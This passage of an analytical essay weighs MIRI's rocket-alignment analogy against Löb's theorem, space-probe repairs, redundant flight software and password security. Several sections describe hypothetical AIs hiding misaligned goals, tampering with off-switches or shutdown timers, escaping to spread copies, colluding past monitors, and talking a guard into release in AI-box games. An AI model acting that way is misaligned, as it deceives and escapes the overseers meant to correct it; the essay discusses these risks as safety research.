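Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a very simple version in 2013. A parent program takes an action only if it has a proof, in some mathematical system T, that the action will achieve its goal. The parent must decide whether to build a child program that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can show that the child will have a proof for every action the child takes. To approve the child, the parent must also show that whatever T proves is true.

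That last step fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Here □φ means "T contains a proof of φ". By Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if □φ, then φ", then T can prove φ. The argument takes five steps and starts by assuming that T proves "if □φ, then φ".

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to "if □L, then φ". Self-referring sentences like this are a standard tool of logic.
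2. Since T can prove that L implies this, it can also prove that if □L, then □□L implies □φ.
3. T can check its own proofs, so it can prove that if □L, then □□L. Together with step 2, this gives "if □L, then □φ".
4. By the starting supposition, □φ implies φ, so T proves "if □L, then φ". But that is L itself, so T has proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L, and step 4 then gives φ.

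The argument works for any φ, so a system that could prove that whatever it proves is true could prove anything, including that a disastrous action would achieve the goal. A parent that reasons soundly therefore can't give this general guarantee even for an exact copy of itself. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

A stronger mathematical system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so each parent could give its child a slightly weaker system. But after finitely many generations, no weaker system would still be useful. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power.

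Both had odd side effects. In one, the agents conclude that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which is false as far as anyone knows. In the other, each agent's trust in its successors depends on a number of unknown size that goes down by one with every generation, and it isn't clear what that number would mean to the agent. Weaver's own approach was to let the second agent think but not act. He suggested that for a self-modifying program, this might mean restricting which parts of its code it could rewrite.

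MIRI did not expect a real AI to fail in this way. Yudkowsky called the problem "a dumb kind of obstacle" and thought that a textbook from 200 years in the future might deal with it in one line. It bothered him that nobody had that line yet. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares tiling to the alignment problem. In tiling, an AI tries to build a successor it can trust with its goals, much as a person tries to build an AI they can trust with theirs. The harder and more relevant case is a successor more intelligent than its maker.

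### Poe's chess player

Yudkowsky makes the same argument as the dialogue, without the fiction, when he tests for confusion by asking whether you could write the program given unlimited computing power. Poe's essay was about the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that had toured since the eighteenth century. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it. He argued that it couldn't be a pure machine because a calculating machine goes from fixed data through fixed steps, whereas a chess opponent is free to choose, so no move follows necessarily from the one before. He added that if anyone found a principle by which a machine could play, they could extend it to make the machine win every game.

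Shannon's method removes Poe's difficulty because it covers every reply the opponent could make, so the machine never has to predict which one will come. The method gives every finished game a value of 1 if the machine wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if it loses. It then works backwards to the start of the game. On the machine's turn, a position takes the highest value among the positions that can follow, and on the opponent's turn it takes the lowest. This gives the best move in every position.

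Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ possible games. A computer that examined a billion a second would need more than 10¹⁰³ years, so exhaustive search is useless in practice. But it reduced the question of whether machines could play chess at all to a problem of approximation. A program could look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions it reached. Deep Blue did broadly this, searching around 200 million positions a second.

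Yudkowsky thought alignment was still where computer chess had been in Poe's time. He also valued the test because it made mistakes easier to spot. People can refute a design simple enough to write on a whiteboard, but not a proposal to combine several machine learning algorithms and hope for the best.

This is a good test of whether people understand a problem, but a poor guide to whether they can make progress on it. Nobody has an exact definition of a good translation, yet engineers trained programs on many examples, and those programs now translate well. A defender of the test could answer that a translation program mostly handles sentences that resemble its examples, whereas the MIRI writers were worried about an AI whose options change. Chess was also an unusually favourable case for Shannon because its rules define winning exactly, while alignment lacks, among other things, an equally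 exact definition of success.

### Why not launch and learn?

Alfonso never gives the reply that many readers find obvious, which is that the first few rockets will miss, perhaps even hurt someone, and engineers will learn from them, as aeroplane builders did. One reader wrote this reply for him in the comments and had Beth answer that the first rocket to fly very high and miss the Moon would destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. Another reader, also writing as Alfonso, said the comparison was getting strained.

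Defenders replied that the dialogue illustrates a kind of work, and that MIRI had argued elsewhere for the need to get things right the first time. One of them wrote that people have to see that there is a problem before anyone can usefully argue about when to solve it. The dialogue did help some readers see the problem. One said it finally helped him understand that MIRI studied tiling agents because they exposed a lack of basic concepts, not because MIRI expected real systems to fail that way.

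The reply doesn't cover Beth's claim that rocket alignment is the most urgent safety problem because it will probably take the most total time. A problem that takes a long time is urgent only if people need the answer before they launch. In Beth's world, a missed launch would lose little more than the rocket, and it would give her colleagues data about how objects move in space. The urgency therefore has to come from there being no second attempt, a claim the dialogue never makes.

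A reader who reviewed the dialogue in 2020, and generally liked it, thought this gap mattered most to people who took AI risk seriously but doubted MIRI's approach. He imagined a sceptic proposing to build AI slightly smarter than people, hold it behind security that only a far smarter system could break, and learn from how it behaves. The defender in his exchange answered that slightly smarter systems may not show how much smarter ones behave. The defender also mentioned two games in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text channel and persuaded the person guarding it to let him out. Those games are weak evidence, because Yudkowsky never published the conversations and a volunteer alone at a keyboard is a poor substitute for a laboratory's security. The point about extrapolation, which repeats the barrel argument, is more serious.

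### Whether there is a law to find

Newton found a single short law that covers both cannonballs and moons. Readers of the dialogue already know this, so theory looks to them like an obviously good bet. If Beth had been working on a problem without a simple underlying law, such as predicting the weather months ahead, Alfonso would have looked wiser.

Bill Hibbard raised a version of this concern in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He noted that AI's recent successes had come from a shift from logic towards statistical learning, whereas the agents in the tiling paper act on logical proofs. Because proofs about the outside world also depend on assumed probabilities, for instance that the agent's memory is reliable, he concluded that they are no more trustworthy than statistical calculations. This criticism also applies to Beth's defence of cannons. She studies them because she can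 say something exact about them, which is a good reason since cannonballs and rockets obey the same law, but nobody has shown that agents that prove theorems and trained neural networks share a comparable law.

Since 2013, MIRI has moved the work from proofs towards probabilities, and found a way for a system to assign almost exactly correct probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Progress on tiling itself was slower. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) called tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, because it directly addresses when one intelligence can trust another. But he knew of nobody else who had worked on it and was still doing so, and he thought the results were a long way from offering practical advice that wasn't already obvious.

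In a reply under that post that appears to be his, he drops the Löbian approach. He had come to think that trying to prove every action safe was a worse plan than trying to show that the whole system is probably safe. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, his current project models human science and AI as two idealised learners and studies when the first should trust the second.

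Other researchers have kept working on the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory, computer science and philosophy. Many of these become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself, and the paper offers two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a more discouraging result. No program that decides which changes an AI may make to itself can always accept every real improvement and reject everything else, if the proposed changes can depend on the program judging them. This holds even when everyone agrees exactly on what counts as an improvement. The intuition is that a change could contain a copy of the judging program and perform badly if the copy approves it and well if the copy rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong.

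This doesn't rule out safe self-improvement, because a cautious judge that rejects some good changes is still possible. But the problem of Newton's cannonball has a one-line answer, while more than a decade of work on its counterpart has produced partial solutions and proofs of what can't be done.

One reader thought the rocket comparison was misleading for another reason. A rocket can be modeled because its welded and bolted parts keep the same functions throughout the flight. An AI that improves itself would be more like a Saturn V that melted down and reshaped its own parts with its exhaust on the way to the Moon.

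### Knowing where the Moon is

Everyone in Beth's world can see the Moon, but the 2020 reviewer pointed out that AI developers have no such target. Even if they could describe precisely how an AI's behaviour will develop, that wouldn't be enough for them to know what behaviour to aim for. He suggested a fairer version of the analogy would ask how to reach the Moon without knowing how things move in space, what else is up there or what exactly the Moon is.

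When Alfonso suggests mapping the Moon's surface for landing sites, Beth says it is too early to choose between craters because nobody can yet hit anything. The same argument applies to AI, since researchers couldn't achieve even the simple aim of the off-switch problem. If they can't specify a small goal, arguing about the ideal one may be premature.

Solving the AI counterpart of Beth's problem would still help AI less than solving hers helped rocketry. Newton's laws let a navigator work out how to reach any chosen point in the sky. A theory of tiling agents would explain how an AI can keep its goal as the AI itself changes, but the AI would keep a bad goal just as well as a good one. If the developers had got the goal slightly wrong, this stability would make the mistake harder to correct. Demski's later plans include work on AI that is uncertain about what people want, and on cases where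 the people themselves aren't sure. He suspects this would also produce systems that accept correction.

### How many tries the Moon took

One commenter defended the idea of succeeding without trial and error by claiming that people landed a spacecraft on the Moon on the second attempt and landed astronauts on the first. The claim about astronauts is correct. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, after two crews had flown to the Moon and back without landing.

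The first half probably counts only the missions the Soviet Union numbered. Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometres in January 1959 because its rocket's upper stage burned for the wrong length of time, and Luna 2 hit it that September. But the Soviet Union had also lost three Moon rockets in 1958 and another in June 1959, all unannounced, so Luna 2 was its sixth attempt. Landing gently was harder, and the Soviet Union first managed it with Luna 9 in 1966, on about its twelfth try.

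The United States did no better at first. NASA built its Ranger probes to photograph the Moon before crashing into it. The first two were test flights that never left low Earth orbit. Ranger 3 missed the Moon by about 37,000 kilometres, and Ranger 5 lost power and missed too. Rangers 4 and 6 hit the Moon without sending back any pictures. Ranger 7 was the first to succeed, returning more than 4,000 photographs in July 1964.

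All of these engineers knew Newton's laws. Their failures came from engines, timers, power supplies and cameras. Without the laws, there would have been little point in launching. The laws gave the engineers a reasonable chance of hitting the Moon, and the engineers improved that chance by testing equipment and fixing whatever had gone wrong on the last flight.

### Steam before thermodynamics

Engineers have also built useful machines long before anyone understood the principles behind them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of English mines by 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of steam engines in 1824. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, put the laws of thermodynamics into their modern form around 1850.

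Carnot was trying to explain machines that already existed. He showed that the difference in temperature between the hot and cold parts limits how much work any heat engine can do. In modern terms, the greatest possible efficiency is 1 − Tc/Th, where Tc and Th are the temperatures of the cold and hot parts, measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 160°C and a condenser at 40°C can turn at most about 28% of its heat into work. Later engineers learned from this what was worth trying, and Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

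Learning by building was deadly. Boilers burst throughout the nineteenth century, and in 1865 an explosion aboard the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. Theory would not have prevented most of these accidents. Better materials, safety valves and regular inspection did more, and people worked out those measures by examining wrecked boilers, which they could do because each explosion was local and left others alive to study it.

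### From one try to theory first

The Moon launches and steam engines help clarify when having only one try means that theory should come first. If Alfonso's world could build only one rocket, its engineers would need Newton's laws, because a small error in speed would make the rocket miss and they would be very unlikely to guess the right speed. The Soviet Union had those laws in 1958, but its first Moon rocket broke up about a minute and a half after launch, so it would also have failed with only one try. Theory was necessary for a good chance of succeeding on the first try, but it was far from sufficient.

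The usual way to succeed on the first important attempt has been to combine theory with a lot of testing, as NASA did with the Saturn V's engines, though prior calculation has sometimes been enough for a first run, as with Enrico Fermi's reactor in 1942. Having only one try is a reason to do all the preparation that helps. It is a reason to favour theory over testing only where the theory is missing and tests can't make up for it.

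Beth herself puts theory first because it takes a long time. One defender of the dialogue added that researchers often need one insight before they can begin looking for the next, though he conceded that nobody knew how hard alignment was. Like Yudkowsky's point about slow progress in textbooks, this is a reason to start early, which doesn't require anyone to delay building.

Newton's work suggests that some theory has to wait for evidence. He started from Kepler's laws, which Kepler had found in Tycho Brahe's decades of planetary measurements, and he could check his idea of gravity against the Moon. Nobody needed to launch anything, because there were already objects in orbit to observe. When Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue in 2018, researchers had no comparable examples of highly capable AI. They had people, who are a poor model for a program that can rewrite its own code, and AI systems that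 could do only a few things well. If a theory of highly capable AI needs observations as Newton's did, some of it can only come after people have started building such AI.

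## Space probes and repair from a distance

If developers have to build capable AI before they fully understand it, they will also have to correct systems that are already running. Space probes are a useful case because engineers can't touch a probe after launch but can often repair it by radio.

### What has to work at launch

The MIRI argument allows for such repairs, provided the probe can still receive them. According to Soares, this depends on the antenna, the receiver and all the code that installs a patch. Engineers can fix a bug in a camera's software by sending a new version, but no new version can get in if the receiver fails.

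A probe can therefore launch with many faults, as long as none of them is in this small group of parts. Likewise, developers would not have to get all of an AI's goals right on the first try, only whatever keeps the AI open to correction, a property that alignment researchers call corrigibility. They would need to notice that something was wrong and still control the computers running the AI, and the AI would have to refrain from stopping them. The off-switch research failed to meet this last requirement. Probe engineers also need to notice faults and keep a working link, but they never have to worry that the probe will try to stop them.

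### Repairs that worked

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. Within days its computer began restarting itself, and each restart ended work for the day. The cause was a conflict between programs sharing one processor. A low-priority program that handled weather data sometimes held a lock on a resource that a high-priority program needed. Normally it released the lock almost at once, but occasionally a medium-priority program interrupted it, and the high-priority program had to wait for both. When it didn't finish on time, a safety check restarted the computer.

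Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) repeated the same activities on a copy of the spacecraft's computer and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. They had seen such a restart before the landing but couldn't reproduce it then. They succeeded this time partly because they had left their debugging tools in the flight software. The operating system already had a setting that lends the waiting program's priority to whichever program holds the lock. The engineers switched it on by radio, and the restarts stopped. JPL used the same operating system on its later Mars rovers.

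Voyager 1 was harder to repair. It had been flying for 46 years when, in November 2023, it began sending a meaningless pattern instead of data. It still received commands, so engineers sent one that prompted the faulty computer to try different parts of its program. One reply contained a copy of the computer's entire memory. The engineers compared this with an older copy and found that about 3% of the memory no longer worked, probably because of a single chip.

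Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers moved its code elsewhere. No single free space was large enough, so they split the code and corrected the references to its old location. They had to wait almost two days to learn whether the first change had worked, because a signal to or from Voyager 1 takes about 22 and a half hours. Readable data returned in April 2024, and all four instruments still in use were sending data again by June.

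Software can also make up for some broken hardware. The main antenna of Galileo, a probe to Jupiter, never opened properly. According to Time's *Lost in Space*, engineers restored 70% of the probe's function. They used a much slower backup antenna and new software that compressed the data.

### When the repair does the damage

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a mission of about 90 days, and was still working more than six years later. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses the lander's loss as its main example of a failed repair. In November 1982, engineers sent new software to manage the lander's ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and contact was lost. Engineers worked out where the antenna might be pointing and tried to reach the lander, without success.

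Yudkowsky compares software updates for a space probe to an aeroplane's wings. Wings hold a plane up, but it is still heavy and will fall if they fail. Likewise, a probe that accepts updates is still out of reach, and if the update system fails, engineers can't repair the probe any more than if they had never built that system.

Mars Global Surveyor, which had mapped Mars from orbit since the late 1990s, failed more slowly. In June 2006, engineers sent an update to the wrong address in the orbiter's memory. This damaged two settings, one that limited how far the solar panels could turn and one that aimed the antenna in an emergency. Nothing went wrong until November, when one of the panels hit its mechanical stop after a routine command to adjust them. The orbiter's software treated this as a jammed joint and turned the craft to a position that left a battery in direct sunlight. The battery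 overheated, the charging system responded as though the battery were overcharged, and both batteries ran down, probably within about 12 hours.

The orbiter's last message had reported alarms but indicated that it had stabilised. The antenna setting was also wrong, so Earth heard nothing more. NASA's review board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. The orbiter's emergency response had helped to destroy it, and the board recommended reviewing whether other spacecraft might overheat in their emergency modes. It also recommended closer checks of unusual changes to stored data.

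A similar mistake interrupted contact with Voyager 2 for only two weeks. In July 2023, engineers accidentally sent commands that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. They restored contact in August by transmitting at very high power. If that had failed, the probe would probably have turned back by itself in October, because its software resets its orientation several times a year.

Unlike Viking 1, Voyager 2 could recover without a command from Earth. An AI could have a similar safeguard, such as a timer that shuts it down unless its developers keep renewing permission. Such a timer is easy to build into ordinary software. But if an AI scores better by staying on, it has the same reason to interfere with a timer as with an off switch, so the timer works only if the AI can't tamper with it.

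### Faults that nobody caught in time

Mars Climate Orbiter never had a problem receiving commands. It fired its thrusters many times on the way to Mars, and a program on the ground estimated how much each firing had changed its path. The program gave its results in pound-force seconds, but the navigators' software required newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45. They had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above the surface, but it came within about 57 kilometres, below the 80 kilometres it needed to survive. Contact ended on 23 September 1999.

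The navigators had noticed that their figures didn't agree, but they raised the matter informally, and nobody traced the cause. The team also discussed a final course correction, which might have saved the orbiter, but decided against it. The investigators recommended that the team running the next mission, Mars Polar Lander, check its units throughout.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay suggested that engineers keep control of a system only while they can correct it faster than it goes off course. Engineers could no longer correct Viking 1 once the link failed, and in practice they could not correct Mars Climate Orbiter because nobody knew what to correct.

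The commenter cites Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, as an example of a fault that no sensor detected. Nautilus' *This Mars Probe Went Missing* (2025) reports that the probe went silent on 21 August 1993, a few days before it was due to enter orbit. Engineers' best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, gathered in the pipes and exploded as the craft prepared its engine. Controllers had switched off the transmitter for this step, as their rules required, so they never saw what happened.

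Yudkowsky stresses that NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test parts in a vacuum, and understood the physics involved essentially exactly. But it couldn't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth, and it lost the probe. The loss is a good argument for caution, and it also counts against relying on theory alone. In the same essay, Yudkowsky denies that MIRI ever thought people could get everything right by pure theory, and says that mathematics can't prove an AI safe in that sense.

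### Three teams and a majority vote

As another example of NASA's caution, Soares said that it has three independent teams write the same software to the same specification, then runs all three versions and follows the majority when they disagree. Each version will have bugs, but all three are unlikely to have one in the same place.

The Space Shuttle, the best-known NASA craft whose computers voted, instead ran identical software on four of its five computers during launch and landing and compared their results. This protected the crew from a broken computer but not from a software bug, which all four would have shared, as Ariane 5's two units did. The fifth computer ran separate software that another company had written. It didn't vote. The crew could switch to it by pressing a button, but they never needed to.

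The extra software also added a new way to fail. On 10 April 1981, shortly before the Shuttle's first launch, the fifth computer couldn't synchronise with the others, and NASA postponed the flight by two days. The cause was a small timing error that had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time engineers started the computers. The main software was so reliable mostly because of slow, careful work. One group wrote the code and another tried to find bugs in it, and for each bug they looked for the weakness in their methods that had let it through. By the mid-1990s, the latest three versions each had about 420,000 lines and one known error.

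Soares's reasoning about independent teams can be tested without relying on his account of NASA. Suppose three programs each fail on a fraction p of inputs, and their failures are independent. The majority is then wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3p² when p is small. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, the majority is wrong on about three in a million.

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the independence assumption. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

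Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But the others often failed on the same cases.

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Some cases were hard for everyone, and programmers who had never met got the same ones wrong. Voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 37. If the failures had been independent, it would have cut the rate to about one in a million.

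Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suggests a similar check for AI, in which cheap language models would continuously read a more powerful system's messages and outputs for signs of malice. Several such monitors would probably be better than one, but their failures may not be independent, since developers train many models on similar text by similar methods. The experiment also covers only accidental agreement, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI systems might collude, which flight computers cannot do.

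### Before and after

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares restated their argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his review of the book, Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, reduces the argument to three claims: a superintelligence built with today's methods will end up with goals its makers didn't intend, it could best achieve those goals without people, and it will be able to get rid of them. The book doesn't forecast when this will happen or by what steps. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to build superintelligence eventually, but only after learning how to direct its goals, and they propose a treaty to restrict the research until then.

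The book's tenth chapter compares alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. In its account, the central difficulty is "the gap between before and after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, the AI must never try, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

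The chapter's online supplement, *A Cursed Problem*, defines alignment modestly as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. Kraus quotes its claim that an AI weak enough to test safely is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. In his summary, the supplement compares relying on tests of the weaker AI to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars after testing it only on Earth. This is the barrel argument again, with the added detail that an attempt to take over would work in the second barrel.

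Kraus isn't convinced that there is a clean break between the two conditions. He suggests that the argument for a clean break may assume a sudden jump in capability, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. If progress is gradual, each generation of AI could help developers make the next one safe, and what they learned might keep applying.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2026 essay that gradual change doesn't remove the gap. Mars Observer travelled to Mars continuously, and NASA still lost it. He compares the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten dollars, when a thief would wait for the larger sum.

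The comparison is fair, but people do learn something by raising the stakes in steps. Thieves who would wait for a billion may be rare, and one who would steal a million is easier to catch. A reader commenting on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly agrees. The reader thinks an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects stronger AIs to come later, and its attempt would warn people. But in the reader's view, this warning wouldn't show how a system almost certain to succeed would behave, because that system would be in a new situation.

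Yudkowsky and his critics agree on more than their tone suggests. In a comment on his essay, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks wrote that each new level of capability carries some chance of irreversible catastrophe, and that work on weaker systems can substantially reduce that chance. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people learn something from such work. Another commenter said the question is whether they will learn enough. Marks saw no reason to change his estimate, because he thought the essay didn't address the most plausible reasons for expecting the work to be useful.

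The record of space probes doesn't settle this either, because some first attempts succeed. Viking 1 landed safely on Mars in NASA's first attempt to land there. In 2012, the Curiosity rover reached the surface on cables hanging from a hovering rocket stage, a method engineers had been able to test only in parts on Earth.

Yudkowsky explains such successes by saying that good engineers attempt only what they already understand. A probe starts from a design that should work according to known physics, and NASA takes great care to make it work in practice. He writes that the same engineers would refuse to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. He thinks scientists understand ageing much better than they understand what goes on inside a language model. This is a narrower case for theory than the one in the rocket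 dialogue, because engineers need only enough theory to know which projects are feasible, even if they must learn the rest by testing.

### Mars Polar Lander

Adler opens his review with Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. He writes that engineers can only approximate landing conditions until a craft enters the Martian atmosphere, and that the lander seems to have met something they hadn't perfectly anticipated.

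The review board at JPL concluded that the lander probably crashed because its legs jolted when they unfolded, well above the ground, and set off the sensors that detect a landing. The software stored this false signal. When it began to check for a landing at a height of about 40 metres, it would have found the signal and shut down the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the planned speed.

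As with Ariane 5, a complete ground test would probably have caught this mistake. Engineers had seen false signals when they tested the legs. They also tested the whole landing system, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, so the fault didn't show. They corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test. The board couldn't be certain of the cause, partly because the lander couldn't send data during its descent. NASA made sure that its next Mars landers could.

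The two 1999 losses also provide some evidence of how much reliability costs, which the readers arguing about Starship lacked. An independent review for NASA estimated that the project behind both craft was underfunded by at least 30%. That is much more than the 1% or 10% one reader had suggested, though far less than the tenfold increase another feared. The estimate is for two small craft based on well-understood physics, so it is weak evidence of what reliable AI would cost.

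Adler's more important point is that a space agency can pay for another attempt. A failed landing sets it back a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars. If the book is right, a failure with superintelligence could kill everyone, and Adler argues that even a 1 or 2% chance of that would be an outlandish risk to accept.

NASA has often paid for that second attempt, and sometimes a third. Mars Observer carried seven scientific investigations, and NASA flew versions of five of them on Mars Global Surveyor, launched in 1996. An instrument for studying the atmosphere flew again on Mars Climate Orbiter, which was also lost, and a successor reached Mars in 2006. Engineers also took a lander built for a cancelled 2001 mission, with much the same design as Mars Polar Lander, fixed its faults and launched it as Phoenix, which landed near the Martian north pole in 2008.

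### How an AI differs from a probe

A faulty probe doesn't deceive the people repairing it. Mars Climate Orbiter's signals were accurate, but people on the ground misinterpreted them. An AI with the wrong goal might hide that goal, like the one in the smiles story, so its reports would be least reliable when its developers needed them most. It could also act faster than people can respond, whereas probe engineers usually have days or months to work on a fault.

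A probe also cannot copy itself, whereas Adler fears that a misaligned superintelligence could escape from its developers' computers and spread across the internet like a virus. Correcting the original would then leave the copies unchanged. He reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic AI risk, fully agrees that an AI will probably escape in this way at some point and do significant damage. Lee doubts whether the damage could amount to extinction.

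Detecting failed alignment early and switching the system off before it can escape would not remove the first-try problem. Adler points out that the detection scheme would then have to work the first time. He is torn, since such measures seem able to add some safety, but he wouldn't want to bet on them at such high stakes. Still, a simple alarm on a computer without a network connection may be much easier to get right than an AI's goals, just as a reliable receiver is easier to build than a reliable probe.

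In other respects, AI developers are much better placed than probe engineers. Their systems run in buildings they can walk into. They can keep every earlier version, and AI companies have withdrawn released models and restored old ones. They can also run an exact copy of a system as often as they like, while the engineers of a one-off spacecraft have only an imperfect replica. A probe has to launch when the planets are in the right position, which for Mars happens about every 26 months. AI developers have no launch window of this kind, though competitors may create a deadline.

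Developers can also read an AI system's entire memory at any moment. Voyager's engineers needed months to get this from a single computer, but they could then find the damage because people had written the original code and kept the documents that explained it. Kraus points out that nobody can look at 500 billion numbers in a language model and tell what behaviour they produce. Better tools for interpreting those numbers would remove much of this disadvantage, and researchers can work on such tools using the AI systems they already have.

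These advantages would help with the plan in *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog that argues alignment researchers should give priority to catching and correcting misaligned systems. The plan's key assumption is that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time, though perhaps only after release. Even if that is true, somebody has to apply the technique and act on the result. The navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter had a working link and figures that didn't agree, but the orbiter was lost because nobody followed up the discrepancy.

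## Cryptography and the intelligent attacker

Flight conditions happened to trigger the faults in Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander, whereas a cipher has to withstand people who look for its faults on purpose. Cryptographers assume that these people are clever, patient and familiar with the design, and the MIRI writers thought that anyone building a powerful AI should take the same approach.

Yudkowsky and Soares both qualified this comparison. In the lecture MIRI published, Yudkowsky said, "Your code is not an intelligent adversary if everything goes right." In the text of his talk on the Future of Life Institute's website, Soares said he wasn't pointing to the risk that AI systems might act as adversaries. Alignment research exists to prevent that, and he called trying to outsmart arbitrarily intelligent adversaries a losing game.

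### Search without malice

In Soares's account, cryptography and AI alignment both involve a search for loopholes. Suppose a program has a dozen flaws, each harmless by itself. Ordinary use is very unlikely to trigger all twelve in the one order that does damage, but an attacker can look for that order. An AI that searches for plans with extreme scores can find equally strange ones, even if it isn't trying to do harm.

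Yudkowsky illustrated this with numbers in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue he published in 2017. Coral, a computer security professional, asks Amber, a philanthropist, to imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them made the program misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find one before the end of the universe. Someone who understood the program might find one deliberately. Amber concludes that the problem is having a clever opponent. Coral says this is almost right, but what matters is that something is selecting for unusual states.

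Even a very simple search program that nobody would call an attacker can do this. Soares mentions an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary program to design an oscillating circuit. One design was a radio that picked up an oscillating signal from nearby equipment and played it back.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that developers should never build an AI that searches for ways around its safeguards, even if they expect the search to find nothing. He suggested asking whether the AI would still be safe if it suddenly became God, though he didn't expect that to happen. If it wouldn't be, it is already looking for plans that would hurt people, and only its lack of ability protects them. The AI built to produce smiles fails this test from the first day, while it is still cheering people up.

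### Hiding the password file

Coral's main example is a computer that checks its users' passwords. The simplest method is to store the passwords in a file, but a thief might read it. A programmer with what Coral calls ordinary paranoia anticipates this and guards against it, perhaps by putting the file in a specially protected part of the disk.

Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer needs the key whenever it checks a password, so the key must be on the computer, and the thief can steal both. Encrypting the key with a second key, and so on up to seven, adds little. A thief who has found a way to read two hidden files can probably read the other five in the same way, much as the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail on the same cases. Each hiding place also needs more code, which may contain the bug that lets the thief in.

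A programmer with a security mindset, in Coral's sense, is bothered by having to assume that nobody can read the file, and looks for a design that doesn't need that assumption. The standard solution is a one-way hash, a function H that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse. When a user chooses a password w, the computer stores H(w) and discards w. At the next login, it applies H to whatever the user types and compares the results. A thief who copies the file gets only hashes, and typing one at the login prompt doesn't work because the computer hashes it again.

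The main defence no longer depends on hiding the file, but professionals still protect it in case the hash has an undiscovered weakness. They also mix a random string, called a salt, into each password before hashing it, so that a thief has to attack each user's entry separately.

Coral recommends writing down the facts on which a system's safety rests, without phrases such as "hard enough" that assume the hoped-for result. For passwords, her two facts are that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The first means, roughly, that a guesser faces at least 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, equally likely possibilities, so the attacker's chance of success is below 1 in 1,100. She supports the limit on guesses by assuming that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that the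 attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, which allows fewer than 780 billion guesses, within the limit of a trillion.

Applying her exercise to her own example exposes a gap. Those limits apply only to someone guessing at the login prompt. A thief who has copied the file can guess on other machines, and a modern graphics card can test around ten billion guesses a second against a fast hash function. At that rate, trying all 2⁵⁰ possibilities takes about 31 hours. The assumption therefore fails in the case hashing is meant to guard against, which is why engineers now use deliberately slow hash functions for passwords.

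Coral also gives a real example. Companies used to send customers email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive them, including bank account details and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever enough programmer might have foreseen this, but refusing to use an address the company didn't control would have prevented it without anyone having to foresee it.

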